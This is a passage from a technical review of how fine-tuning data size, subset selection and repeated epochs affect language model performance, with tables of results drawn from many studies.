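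Their own selection method did better. It selects more examples from tasks with large gradients and, within each task, favours examples whose gradients resemble those of the rest. Training on 100,000 examples chosen this way gave 100.3% of the full-data score. Preferring tasks with large gradients is a crude way to avoid mastered material. But the method changes both the mixture of tasks and the choice of examples within them, so this comparison cannot show that avoiding mastered material caused the improvement.

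### Why a random subset is the test that matters

Suppose a model scores 70 after training on a whole dataset and 70 after training on a quarter of it chosen by some selection method. Training on a random quarter helps show whether the method found the examples that matter or any quarter would have done as well. If the random quarter also gives 70, the dataset is redundant for this test and the method added nothing. If it gives 60, the method added ten points over random selection.

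*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples by the structure of the reasoning and kept the best 15,607. Training on this selection gave an average of 69.5, the same as training on the full dataset, but a random 15,607 examples gave 69.0. The developers had predicted that selection would beat random choice by more than two points. An earlier impression that smaller datasets were better also turned out to be unsupported, because the smaller datasets had come from different versions of the data.

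A single random subset is not a reliable baseline for judging selection methods, because scores vary from draw to draw. Xia and colleagues drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from the roughly one million in OpenHermes2.5. With Llama3-8B, the average scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. A selection method could therefore beat an unlucky draw by two points even if it were no better than random selection.

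They then compared six selection methods with the random draws, on OpenHermes2.5 and on 440,000 real conversations from WildChat. No method reliably beat random selection on either dataset with either of two models, and some did clearly worse. Methods that aimed for variety tended to beat those that scored examples one by one, and most of the scoring methods improved when they had to pick from every cluster of similar examples. This suggests that random selection is hard to beat because it keeps roughly the same mix of examples as the full dataset.

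Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this explanation. They scored how difficult each example is for the model in five ways, such as by its perplexity, and trained on the hardest examples. This is fairly close to dropping what the model has mastered, if high probability counts as mastery. On three question-answering datasets, selecting by these scores did no better than selecting at random in most cases. Training on half the data usually matched training on all of it, however they chose the half.

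Pandia and colleagues then grouped the examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. The random subsets always differed least. Across methods and subset sizes, models trained on subsets that differed more tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Part of this correlation may reflect subset size, because smaller subsets tend to have a more lopsided mix and produce less accurate models.

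The harm from keeping only hard examples was clearest on a varied sample of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3. OLMo 2 7B scored 11.5 on BBH after fine-tuning on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity, compared with 47.4 after fine-tuning on a random 500. Fine-tuning on 2,500 examples, one from each cluster, worked about as well as using the full data on MMLU and BBH.

At a larger scale, one method does beat random selection. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from up to 5.8 million examples after removing exact duplicates. They used each method to choose 326,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them and tested it on seven tasks. Most methods did worse than a random subset balanced across data sources. The best method, RDS+, compares each training example with a few sample questions for each task and keeps the most similar.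 It averaged 50.9, against 47.5 for balanced random selection and 50.8 for all 5.8 million examples.

This is strong evidence that much of a very large collection can be left out. But RDS+ had an advantage separate from the four reasons above, because it used samples of the kinds of questions the tests would ask. When Ivison and colleagues gave it a separate set of chat prompts instead, it still reached 50.4 with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1 8B and a newer data collection, its score fell to 67.3 after the same change, far below the 74.7 for balanced random selection.

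The comparisons below all include a full dataset, a random subset and a selected subset. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model | Examples, full → subset | Full | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AlpaGasus 7B, MMLU only | 52,000 → 9,000 | 40.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B, % of full score | 665,000 → 100,000 | 100 | 95.2 | 100.3 |
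| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 62,562 → 15,607 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Xia and colleagues, Llama3-8B, OpenHermes2.5 | 1 million → 10,000 | 57.2 | 53.0 (mean of five) | 53.5 (best of six methods) |
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 5.8 million → 326,000 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 939,000 → 50,000 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 |

In every row, the random subset scores lower than the full dataset, usually by a few points, so the datasets are highly redundant but not completely. Subsets chosen by the best selection methods match the full dataset and sometimes do slightly better.

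A subset's advantage over the full dataset can depend on the type of test. For Cui and colleagues' full method, nearly all of the gain comes from tests on which a language model judges the answers. The selected 50,000 examples led the full dataset by 2.7 to 10 points on those tests. On the six tests with fixed answers, the two were within 0.7 points of each other at all three model sizes. The gain on the judged tests may reflect better answers, but it could also reflect the judging model's preferences. Ivison and colleagues saw an extreme case. Selecting by instruction-following difficulty, which compares a response's perplexity with and without its instruction, scored higher than RDS+ on the judged chat test but only 17 on a reading test where random selection scored 88.

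An equal score can also mislead, because a subset can easily match the full dataset on a test that the full dataset does not help with. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Llama3-8B scored 65.3 on MMLU before any fine-tuning, 63.9 after training on all of OpenHermes2.5, and 62.7 to 63.8 after training on random subsets. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that studies often omit the model's score before fine-tuning, which readers need to spot such cases.

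None of this counts the compute used to select the data. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) points out that a subset can be better data and still not justify the compute needed to find it. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) counted that compute for image classifiers. Random sampling or the full data beat the sophisticated methods at every budget they tried on two datasets.

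### Where more data still helps

The case for using the whole dataset is clearest when a model must learn new facts. Pan and colleagues trained models of several sizes on facts that appeared with very different frequencies. Each model learned the common facts but failed on those below some frequency threshold, which was higher for smaller models. Their theory also predicts that during fine-tuning a model first learns the new format and keeps most of what it already knows. That would explain why 1,000 examples can teach a chat style but not a body of facts. The frequency threshold also suggests caution about removing near-duplicates, because a model may need several statements of a rare fact to learn it.

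Skills with strict right answers also tend to need more data than style does. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, 1,000 examples of a specific task improved performance on that task far more than LIMA's 1,000 general examples did. Pandia and colleagues' best subset matched the full data on MMLU with 5% of the examples, but on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was still almost six points behind with 25%. The 50,000 examples that Cui and colleagues selected also trailed the full dataset on HumanEval at all three model sizes, by 1.2 to 6.1 points.

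Sometimes a small amount of the right data is enough to fill a gap in a dataset. LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Adding many more single questions might not have taught the model this, so the number of examples is a poor measure of what a dataset covers.

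Developers still use large datasets to train general assistants, which have to do many things. Tülu 3's 939,000 conversations are typical of open post-training datasets, which Ivison and colleagues say contain hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. In their experiments, training on 326,000 examples chosen by the selection method RDS+ matched training on all 5.8 million, but it took more than a million to do better. Nayak and colleagues found that the advantage of the best selection methods shrank as the subsets grew.

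Xia and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that a small subset is enough, even though they claim in their title that random selection is almost all one needs. In all four combinations of model and dataset, training on the full dataset scored 1.2 to 4.2 points higher than the average for random subsets of 10,000 examples. On grade-school maths, Llama3-8B scored 73.2 with all of OpenHermes2.5 and between 53.9 and 59.7 with the random subsets. But every run lasted three epochs, so training on the full dataset also involved about 100 times as many updates. Some of its lead may come from the extra updates rather than the additional examples.

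## What happens when ordinary instruction data is repeated for many epochs?

Developers can also get more updates out of a dataset by repeating its examples, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by people (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs raised both human ratings of the answers and scores from a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score.

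Repetition harmed the reward model's accuracy as well as its loss. People ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each answer appeared in several comparisons. An answer from a set of nine, for example, appeared in eight. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, this repetition made the model overfit in a single epoch. When they put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update, the overfitting stopped, and both validation loss and validation accuracy improved. Repetition probably harmed accuracy here because a comparison has one right answer, while a prompt has many good responses.

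The best-known measurements of repetition come from pretraining, where most developers had used a single epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters and compared repeated text with fresh text at equal compute. Their largest model ended with only 0.5% higher validation loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They summarized the results in a formula for the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as the repeated data:

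$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. By the formula, four passes are equivalent to 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5. No amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16 fresh passes. The formula has no term for harm from repetition, although some models did get worse. In runs of 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through.

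Four epochs may not be as safe in fine-tuning as in pretraining. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses billions of tokens, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already predicts most of the tokens in a few thousand responses and can memorize the rest within a few passes.

### Small datasets with short responses

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, linked overfitting to small datasets and short responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven instruction datasets with about 1,000 to 13,500 examples each. After training on 5,305 examples from Alpaca, the model's average score on 18 benchmarks fell from 49.3 to 45.3. When given the training instructions again, it also reproduced much of the wording of the reference responses, scoring 72 on BLEU, which measures shared runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100. After training on LIMA's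 examples, the model scored only 18.

To remedy this, they included the instruction tokens in the loss, so that the model also had to predict the request. On the Alpaca examples, this raised the benchmark average to 47.5 and slowed the decline over successive epochs. They then penalized the model for moving away from the original model's predictions, using 9,229 examples from another dataset, Dolly. The benchmark average recovered from 45.5 to 49.3, but the model won only 0.04% of comparisons on a chat test, down from 2.28% without the penalty. This suggests that the model kept its old abilities mainly because it learned almost nothing from the new examples.

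These results show that fine-tuning on small instruction datasets can damage a model, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from repetition, since even one epoch on a narrow dataset may lower scores on other tasks.

### Four production tasks for up to eight epochs

O'Neill and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on ordinary production data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets (support, leasing, security and docs), using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, for one, two, four or eight epochs. The prompts are roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens long, and the average response length ranges from about 130 tokens for support to 3,000 for docs. Each epoch count was a separate run in which the learning rate decayed fully. This makes the comparison fairer than one between checkpoints from a single long run, where the early checkpoints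 still have a high learning rate.

They tracked validation loss, the task score, and accuracy on IFEval, a general test of following instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. The language model GPT-5.5 graded the tasks by criteria the customers had approved.

Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs for every model, method and task. It then rose through the eighth epoch, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The task score did not fall, though O'Neill and colleagues describe it in one place as holding or rising through eight epochs and in another as not improving after two. Either way, a developer who measured only the task score would have seen no harm from training for eight epochs.

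The harm showed up on IFEval, where accuracy fell with more epochs in about half of the cases. The worst reported case was full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task, where accuracy fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning itself, because untuned 8B models scored 0.78 and even two epochs lowered accuracy. But in the support case, the model lost only 0.05 over the first two epochs and another 0.39 over the next six.

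After the longest runs, the models also scored 0.05 to 0.44 lower on the three tasks they had not trained on. The leasing results are the most relevant to mastery because the untuned models were already good at leasing, so training on it barely raised their leasing scores. It still lowered their scores on the other tasks. O'Neill and colleagues report these drops only for the longest runs, so it is unclear how much of the decline a single epoch would have caused.

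The steady task scores are weaker evidence of quality than they appear because the same criteria were used to create the training data and to score the models. A model drafted each training response and revised it until the task's evaluator accepted it. With more epochs, the fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to satisfy this particular evaluator. IFEval is a useful check because it was not part of that process.

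The learning rate may also account for some of the erosion. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs twice, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 at the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that decaying the rate reduces the damage from eight epochs.

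### Fresh examples compared with repeated ones

The erosion might come from long training on a narrow task rather than from repeating examples. O'Neill and colleagues partly separated these two causes by adding new examples. They used LoRA on three of the tasks, training on 10,000 or 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs.

Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with half as many passes over 10,000 (for example, one epoch instead of two) lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. But the runs in each of those 18 comparisons must have had different numbers of updates, because no choice of one, two or four epochs makes the total number of examples processed the same for both sizes.

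More data did not make longer training worthwhile either. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, the loss was always higher after four epochs than after one or two, whichever was lower. IFEval accuracy fell between one and four epochs in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average, although each score came from only 50 prompts.

The 12 matched comparisons are strong evidence that fresh examples help a model predict held-out responses, but much weaker evidence that they lead to better answers. The comparisons use validation loss, which did not track answer quality in the eight-epoch runs. The follow-up also included task scores, but these came from 50 examples per model and were too noisy to show whether fresh examples improve answers. The advantage of fresh data also depends on the kind of data. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating long reasoning traces worked better than using fresh ones for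 the same number of updates.

### Over-memorization

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues looked for damage that can occur despite a good test score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a set of synthetic problems based on GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH (competition maths). The model's perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions was 4.5 times as high after ten epochs as after three, but its accuracy was slightly better.

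| | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH accuracy | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Average accuracy on six other tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Detectability of training examples (50 is chance) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

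The losses in accuracy are small. Almost half of the drop on the six other tests comes from the science and maths questions in MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both figures are below the 25% that guessing among four options would give, so the models were probably failing to answer in the expected form. Without those questions, the drop shrinks to 1.2 points.

The test with an added sentence is more convincing. Ruan and colleagues appended neutral phrases to the prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." On average, the phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for the three-epoch model and 4.0 points for the ten-epoch model. The ten-epoch model was more accurate than the three-epoch model without the phrases, but less accurate with each of the four. Still, the average gap with the phrases was only 1.7 points, or about 22 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

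The loss of variety was larger and more consistent. It also appeared with Mistral and Gemma models, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the models made three or more attempts at each GSM8K problem, the three-epoch model was more likely than the ten-epoch model to get at least one right. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, did not help the ten-epoch model catch up when a separate model picked the best of its attempts.

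Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ruan and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, and most of the ten-epoch model's answers scored above 0.9, so users had less warning when an answer was wrong. The last row of the table shows a privacy risk for companies that fine-tune on private records. If someone is given one training example and one unseen example and guesses that the one with the lower loss was in the training data, they would be right 58.5% of the time after three epochs and 72.2% after ten.

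Some damage from repetition may appear only during further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained two models to equal accuracy, one that saw each solution about eight times and one that saw each solution once. After further instruction tuning on the same LoRA weights, the model trained on repeated solutions lost 9.6 points more than the other.

The learning rate largely determined how soon over-memorization began. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate in the main comparison, test perplexity took 20 epochs to reach a similar level, and accuracy stayed above 70%. At 2 × 10⁻⁶, the model had still not memorized its training data after ten epochs. The effect of model size is less clear. Ruan and colleagues found that larger models over-memorized more among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but O'Neill and colleagues saw validation loss climb faster in Qwen3-1.7B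 than in the 8B models.

Most of these experiments use maths problems, but Ruan and colleagues also trained on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, which is much closer to ordinary instruction data. They measured how often GPT-4o rated the model's answers above those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

| Epoch | Test perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.9% |
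| 3 | 3.23 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 8 | 12.65 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 21.88 | 10.8% |

The pattern resembles InstructGPT's. Perplexity was lowest after the first epoch, but the win rate almost doubled over the next five. Further epochs did not improve the win rate, while perplexity more than tripled.

### Merging checkpoints and reweighting tokens

Ruan and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of long training without its side effects. The simpler one averages the weight changes from the third and tenth epochs and requires no further training. The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six other tests, better than either checkpoint alone.

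The alternative multiplies each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with probability 0.99 keeps 1% of its usual weight, and one with probability 0.20 keeps 80%. After ten epochs, the reweighted model matched ordinary training on GSM8K, with less than half the perplexity. It averaged 60.9% on the six other tests, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. Its chance of solving a problem within several attempts rose between the third and tenth epochs, but fell with ordinary training.

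The reweighted model saw the same examples just as often, but training changed how strongly it raised the probability of tokens the model already predicted well. This suggests that repetition does much of its harm by pushing mastered tokens further towards certainty. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one model and one dataset, and more than half of the gain on the six tests comes from the MMLU questions that both models answered poorly.

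This is consistent with *ProFit*'s experiments, in which training only on low-probability tokens did very badly, because reweighting keeps every token in the loss. A well-predicted token therefore regains its weight if the model starts to forget it.

### Why loss can rise while accuracy holds

The reference answer to a held-out instruction is usually one of many valid answers, so its loss rises when long training shifts probability to the others. Accuracy can improve at the same time because it depends on the combined probability of all the correct answers.

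Suppose a test has an easy problem and a hard one, each with two correct solutions, A and B, and the reference solution for both is B. Early in training, the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 on the easy problem, and 0.06 and 0.04 on the hard one. Later, it puts more probability on its most likely answer to each problem. On the easy problem that answer is A, which rises to 0.98 while B falls to 0.01. On the hard problem it is a wrong answer, so A falls to 0.009 and B to 0.001.

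| Average over the two problems | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the reference, summed over the response | 2.21 | 5.76 |
| Pass@1 | 45% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 83% | 55% |

The loss more than doubles, but the model is right more often when it gets one attempt at a problem. When it gets ten attempts, it does much worse than before, because it now keeps giving the same wrong answer to hard problems.

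For a related reason, multiple-choice scores can fail to reflect a rising loss. These tests often check only whether the model finds the correct option more likely than the others. If the loss on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on a wrong option rises from 2.3 to 3.2, the gap between them widens from 0.3 to 0.7 in favor of the correct option. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that this gap kept growing after validation loss began to rise in a one-billion-parameter model pretrained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. On programming tests, where the model has to write out its answer, performance eventually declined, usually some time after the loss began to rise.

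### Validation loss as a stopping rule

A common rule is to stop training when validation loss starts to rise. This rule would have stopped InstructGPT's fine-tuning after one epoch and most of O'Neill and colleagues' runs after about two. In both cases, further training produced answers that were judged as good or better.

Ruan and colleagues compared choosing checkpoints by validation perplexity with choosing them by validation accuracy. With LoRA, choosing by perplexity gave the second epoch and choosing by accuracy gave the ninth. The ninth-epoch model was 1.3 points better on GSM8K and MATH but 2.7 points worse on less similar tests. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, the later checkpoint was 3.0 points better on GSM8K and MATH and no worse on the other tests. With both LoRA and PiSSA, the first-epoch checkpoint did best on the less similar tests, but neither rule selected it. They recommend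 training for one to four epochs and choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity is within a set range.

Stopping training early can sacrifice far more performance when a model learns to act over many steps. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs, but the share of tasks the model completed could keep improving much later, even on harder tasks than those it had trained on. Performance dropped sharply at some late checkpoints, so using the last one would also have been risky. The developers therefore tested the model on the tasks at several points in the run.

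Part of a rise in validation loss can also be reversible. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Guanaco, a dataset of chat conversations, and then adjusted the checkpoints without further training. The adjustments included averaging weights from different points in training and rescaling the logits to correct overconfidence. These changes reversed the ranking of the first and second epochs on perplexity, and of the second and third on MMLU. A developer who planned to make such adjustments but used the unadjusted results to decide when to stop would have stopped too early.

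Validation loss did pick a good stopping point in Fithian, Skobelev and Han's *Don't Repeat Yourself* (September 2026). They wanted a model whose attempts at a programming problem would differ from one another. They had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each problem, asking each time for one unlike the previous ones, and then fine-tuned it on all five. To choose the number of epochs, they held out a tenth of the problems with all their solutions. They also measured pass@100 on the benchmark problems, which were the source of the training data.

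| Epoch | Validation loss, HumanEval+ | Pass@100, HumanEval+ | Pass@100, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 0.389 | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 0.444 | 95.5% | 87.2% |

On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, validation loss was lowest and pass@100 highest after the second epoch. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, and the first and second epochs tied for the best pass@100. Holding out 30% of the problems instead of 10% led to the same choices of epoch.

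The differences between epochs were small. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the second and third epochs were less than one point apart. On MBPP+, the second epoch led the third by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.4. The models from all three epochs scored far higher than the untuned model, which reached 85.1% on HumanEval+ and 74.9% on MBPP+, so the choice of epoch mattered much less than the choice of training data.

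Validation loss and pass@100 probably agreed because the held-out data contained five deliberately different solutions to each problem. A model that gave nearly all its probability to one solution would have had a high loss on the other four, so validation loss measured something close to coverage, which pass@100 also measures. With only one reference per prompt, it is harder to tell from the loss whether a model has lost most of its valid answers or merely prefers a different wording, so a developer who cares about coverage has to sample several answers per prompt and check them.

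O'Neill and colleagues found a decline in general instruction-following that neither validation loss nor pass@k on the trained task would reveal. They conclude that this decline should set the limit on epochs, and they advise staying near two and adding fresh examples where possible. For their data, stopping based on validation loss would also have ended the run at roughly two epochs.

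## Why does repetition help with long reasoning traces?

Training on long reasoning traces for only two epochs can miss most of the benefit. A reasoning trace is a response with thousands of tokens of working before the answer. Another model, called the teacher, usually writes it. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on such traces while holding the number of updates fixed. The model averaged 22.6% on hard problems with two epochs and 38.8% with 32.

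### Many passes over few traces

The traces came from Dolci, the dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. Kopiczko and colleagues dropped examples longer than 10,000 tokens and drew nested training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples. They started from three base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. They trained each combination of dataset size and number of epochs as a separate run with a full learning-rate schedule.

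They tested the models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of 30 competition maths problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests after 51,200 updates, with token accuracy on the training data in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
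|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 2 × 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8) | 18.9 (79.4) | 16.2 (81.5) |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 64 × 800 | 38.9 (100) | 34.4 (100) | 18.7 (100) |
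| 128 × 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

AIME is a small test, but the gains are large and appear in all three models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved at least once in several attempts also rose, from 40% after one epoch to 74% after 32 (with 4 attempts per problem on GPQA and 16 on AIME). By contrast, Ruan and colleagues found that long training on short maths solutions made repeated attempts less useful.

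Validation loss rose with the number of epochs, but repetition did comparatively little harm to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B either repeatedly on 200 examples or once on larger datasets, again with the same number of updates. Its MMLU score fell in both cases, but less with repetition. However, they scored MMLU by the probability the model gave each option, so this test would not reveal a decline in how well the model writes or follows instructions.

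### Token accuracy as a stopping rule

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until token accuracy on the training data approaches 100%. They measured this accuracy on 200 training examples and found that it depended almost entirely on the number of epochs. Sixteen epochs brought it close to 100% whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200.

For Olmo3-7B, going past that point wasted compute but did no harm. The Qwen models did best slightly earlier, at 97.7% for the 8B model and 96.1% for the 4B model. By the time Qwen3-4B reached 99.9%, it had lost 3.4 points. A threshold a little below 100% would therefore have suited these models better, though three models are too few to choose an exact threshold.

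The later declines are hard to interpret because, with the number of updates fixed, training for more epochs means using fewer examples. Qwen3-4B trained on 6,400 examples at 8 epochs and 400 at 128 epochs, so the drop from 29.1% to 12.4% could come from too much repetition, too little variety, or both.

In these results, training stops helping at about the point where the model has mastered its examples, if mastery means assigning a high probability to the reference response. A rule based on validation loss would have stopped training much earlier.

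### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

Kopiczko and colleagues cut off each response at 30,000 tokens. A model that is still reasoning at that point has given no answer, so the attempt counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32. On GPQA, the one-epoch model scored 11.5%, less than half the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four options.

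An appendix to the paper breaks down 792 attempts at GPQA questions. The overall scores in the appendix are 2 to 8 points higher than the main results for the same settings.

| Epochs × examples | Attempts finished | Correct, all attempts | Correct, finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

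Repetition may have improved the model's reasoning as well as taught it to finish. Although accuracy on finished attempts barely changed, the one-epoch model probably finished on easier questions. If so, getting 41% right on nearly all the questions takes better reasoning than getting 43% right on the easiest third.

We can roughly separate the two effects by supposing that each model had guessed at random whenever it ran out of space. The one-epoch model would then score 30.6% on GPQA and the 16-epoch model 40.4%, which would shrink the gap from 27 points to 10. So finishing probably accounts for at least 60% of the gain on GPQA. On AIME, a random guess is almost never right, and the paper gives no such breakdown.

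Every response ends with one end marker, so each of these runs trained on 51,200 end markers, and the one-epoch model had plenty of examples of how to stop. But it may have been unable to bring its reasoning to a point where an ending was likely. If so, finishing is partly a sign of better reasoning rather than a separate skill.

Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing several on the one-epoch run, then used the same rate for every run. If anything, this favored the one-epoch run, which makes the advantage they found for repetition more convincing. They also used one example per batch, which is unusual, and their experiments don't show whether repetition helps as much with larger batches.

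### Long traces get worse before they get better

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with larger batches. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems with correct solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Every run had 640 updates. They tested the models on AIME, GPQA and IFEval, and also on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

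| | 20,000 examples, 1 epoch, batch of 32 | 2,500 examples, 8 epochs, batch of 32 | 20,000 examples, 8 epochs, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| GPQA | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| IFEval | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |

The two runs with batches of 32 processed the same number of examples, so they can be compared fairly. The run that repeated examples scored 13.7 points higher on AIME, so the advantage is not limited to training on one example at a time. One-pass training did better on only one of the nine measures, a test of spotting made-up information.

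The run with 20,000 examples and eight epochs did best on most measures, but it processed eight times as many examples. Ren and colleagues credit the more varied data. The larger batches could also have helped, since batch size changed along with the dataset. Either way, new traces still seem worth having for a developer with enough compute to repeat them.

They also tested the model repeatedly during the eight-epoch run on 20,000 examples. These are averages over three runs:

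| Updates | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 24.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 39.1% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Performance outside mathematics fell sharply and then recovered. The low point came a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before any example had been repeated, so repetition did not cause the drop. A developer who tested only after one epoch would have concluded that the training had damaged instruction following, but after eight epochs the model followed instructions better than it had at the start.

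Early in training, the model wrote extremely long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. On one geometry problem, the model at 40 updates derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, got a different result with a second method, and then found and corrected the error. This supports the idea that Kopiczko and colleagues' one-epoch models failed to finish partly because they reasoned poorly.

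With the same data and schedule, the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models recovered but gained less than the 14B model. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse, and its responses stayed long to the end. Kopiczko and colleagues' smallest model also peaked earliest, so a number of epochs that works well for one model may be too many for a smaller one.

Ren and colleagues then tried to make the 14B model overfit. Sixteen epochs with a decaying learning rate did not lower scores on most tests. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics began to fall late in the run. When they also doubled the rate to 10⁻⁴, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, and responses grew longer again. A model can therefore be overtrained on long traces, but in this case it took many epochs and a high learning rate that never decayed.

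### What do the extra passes teach?

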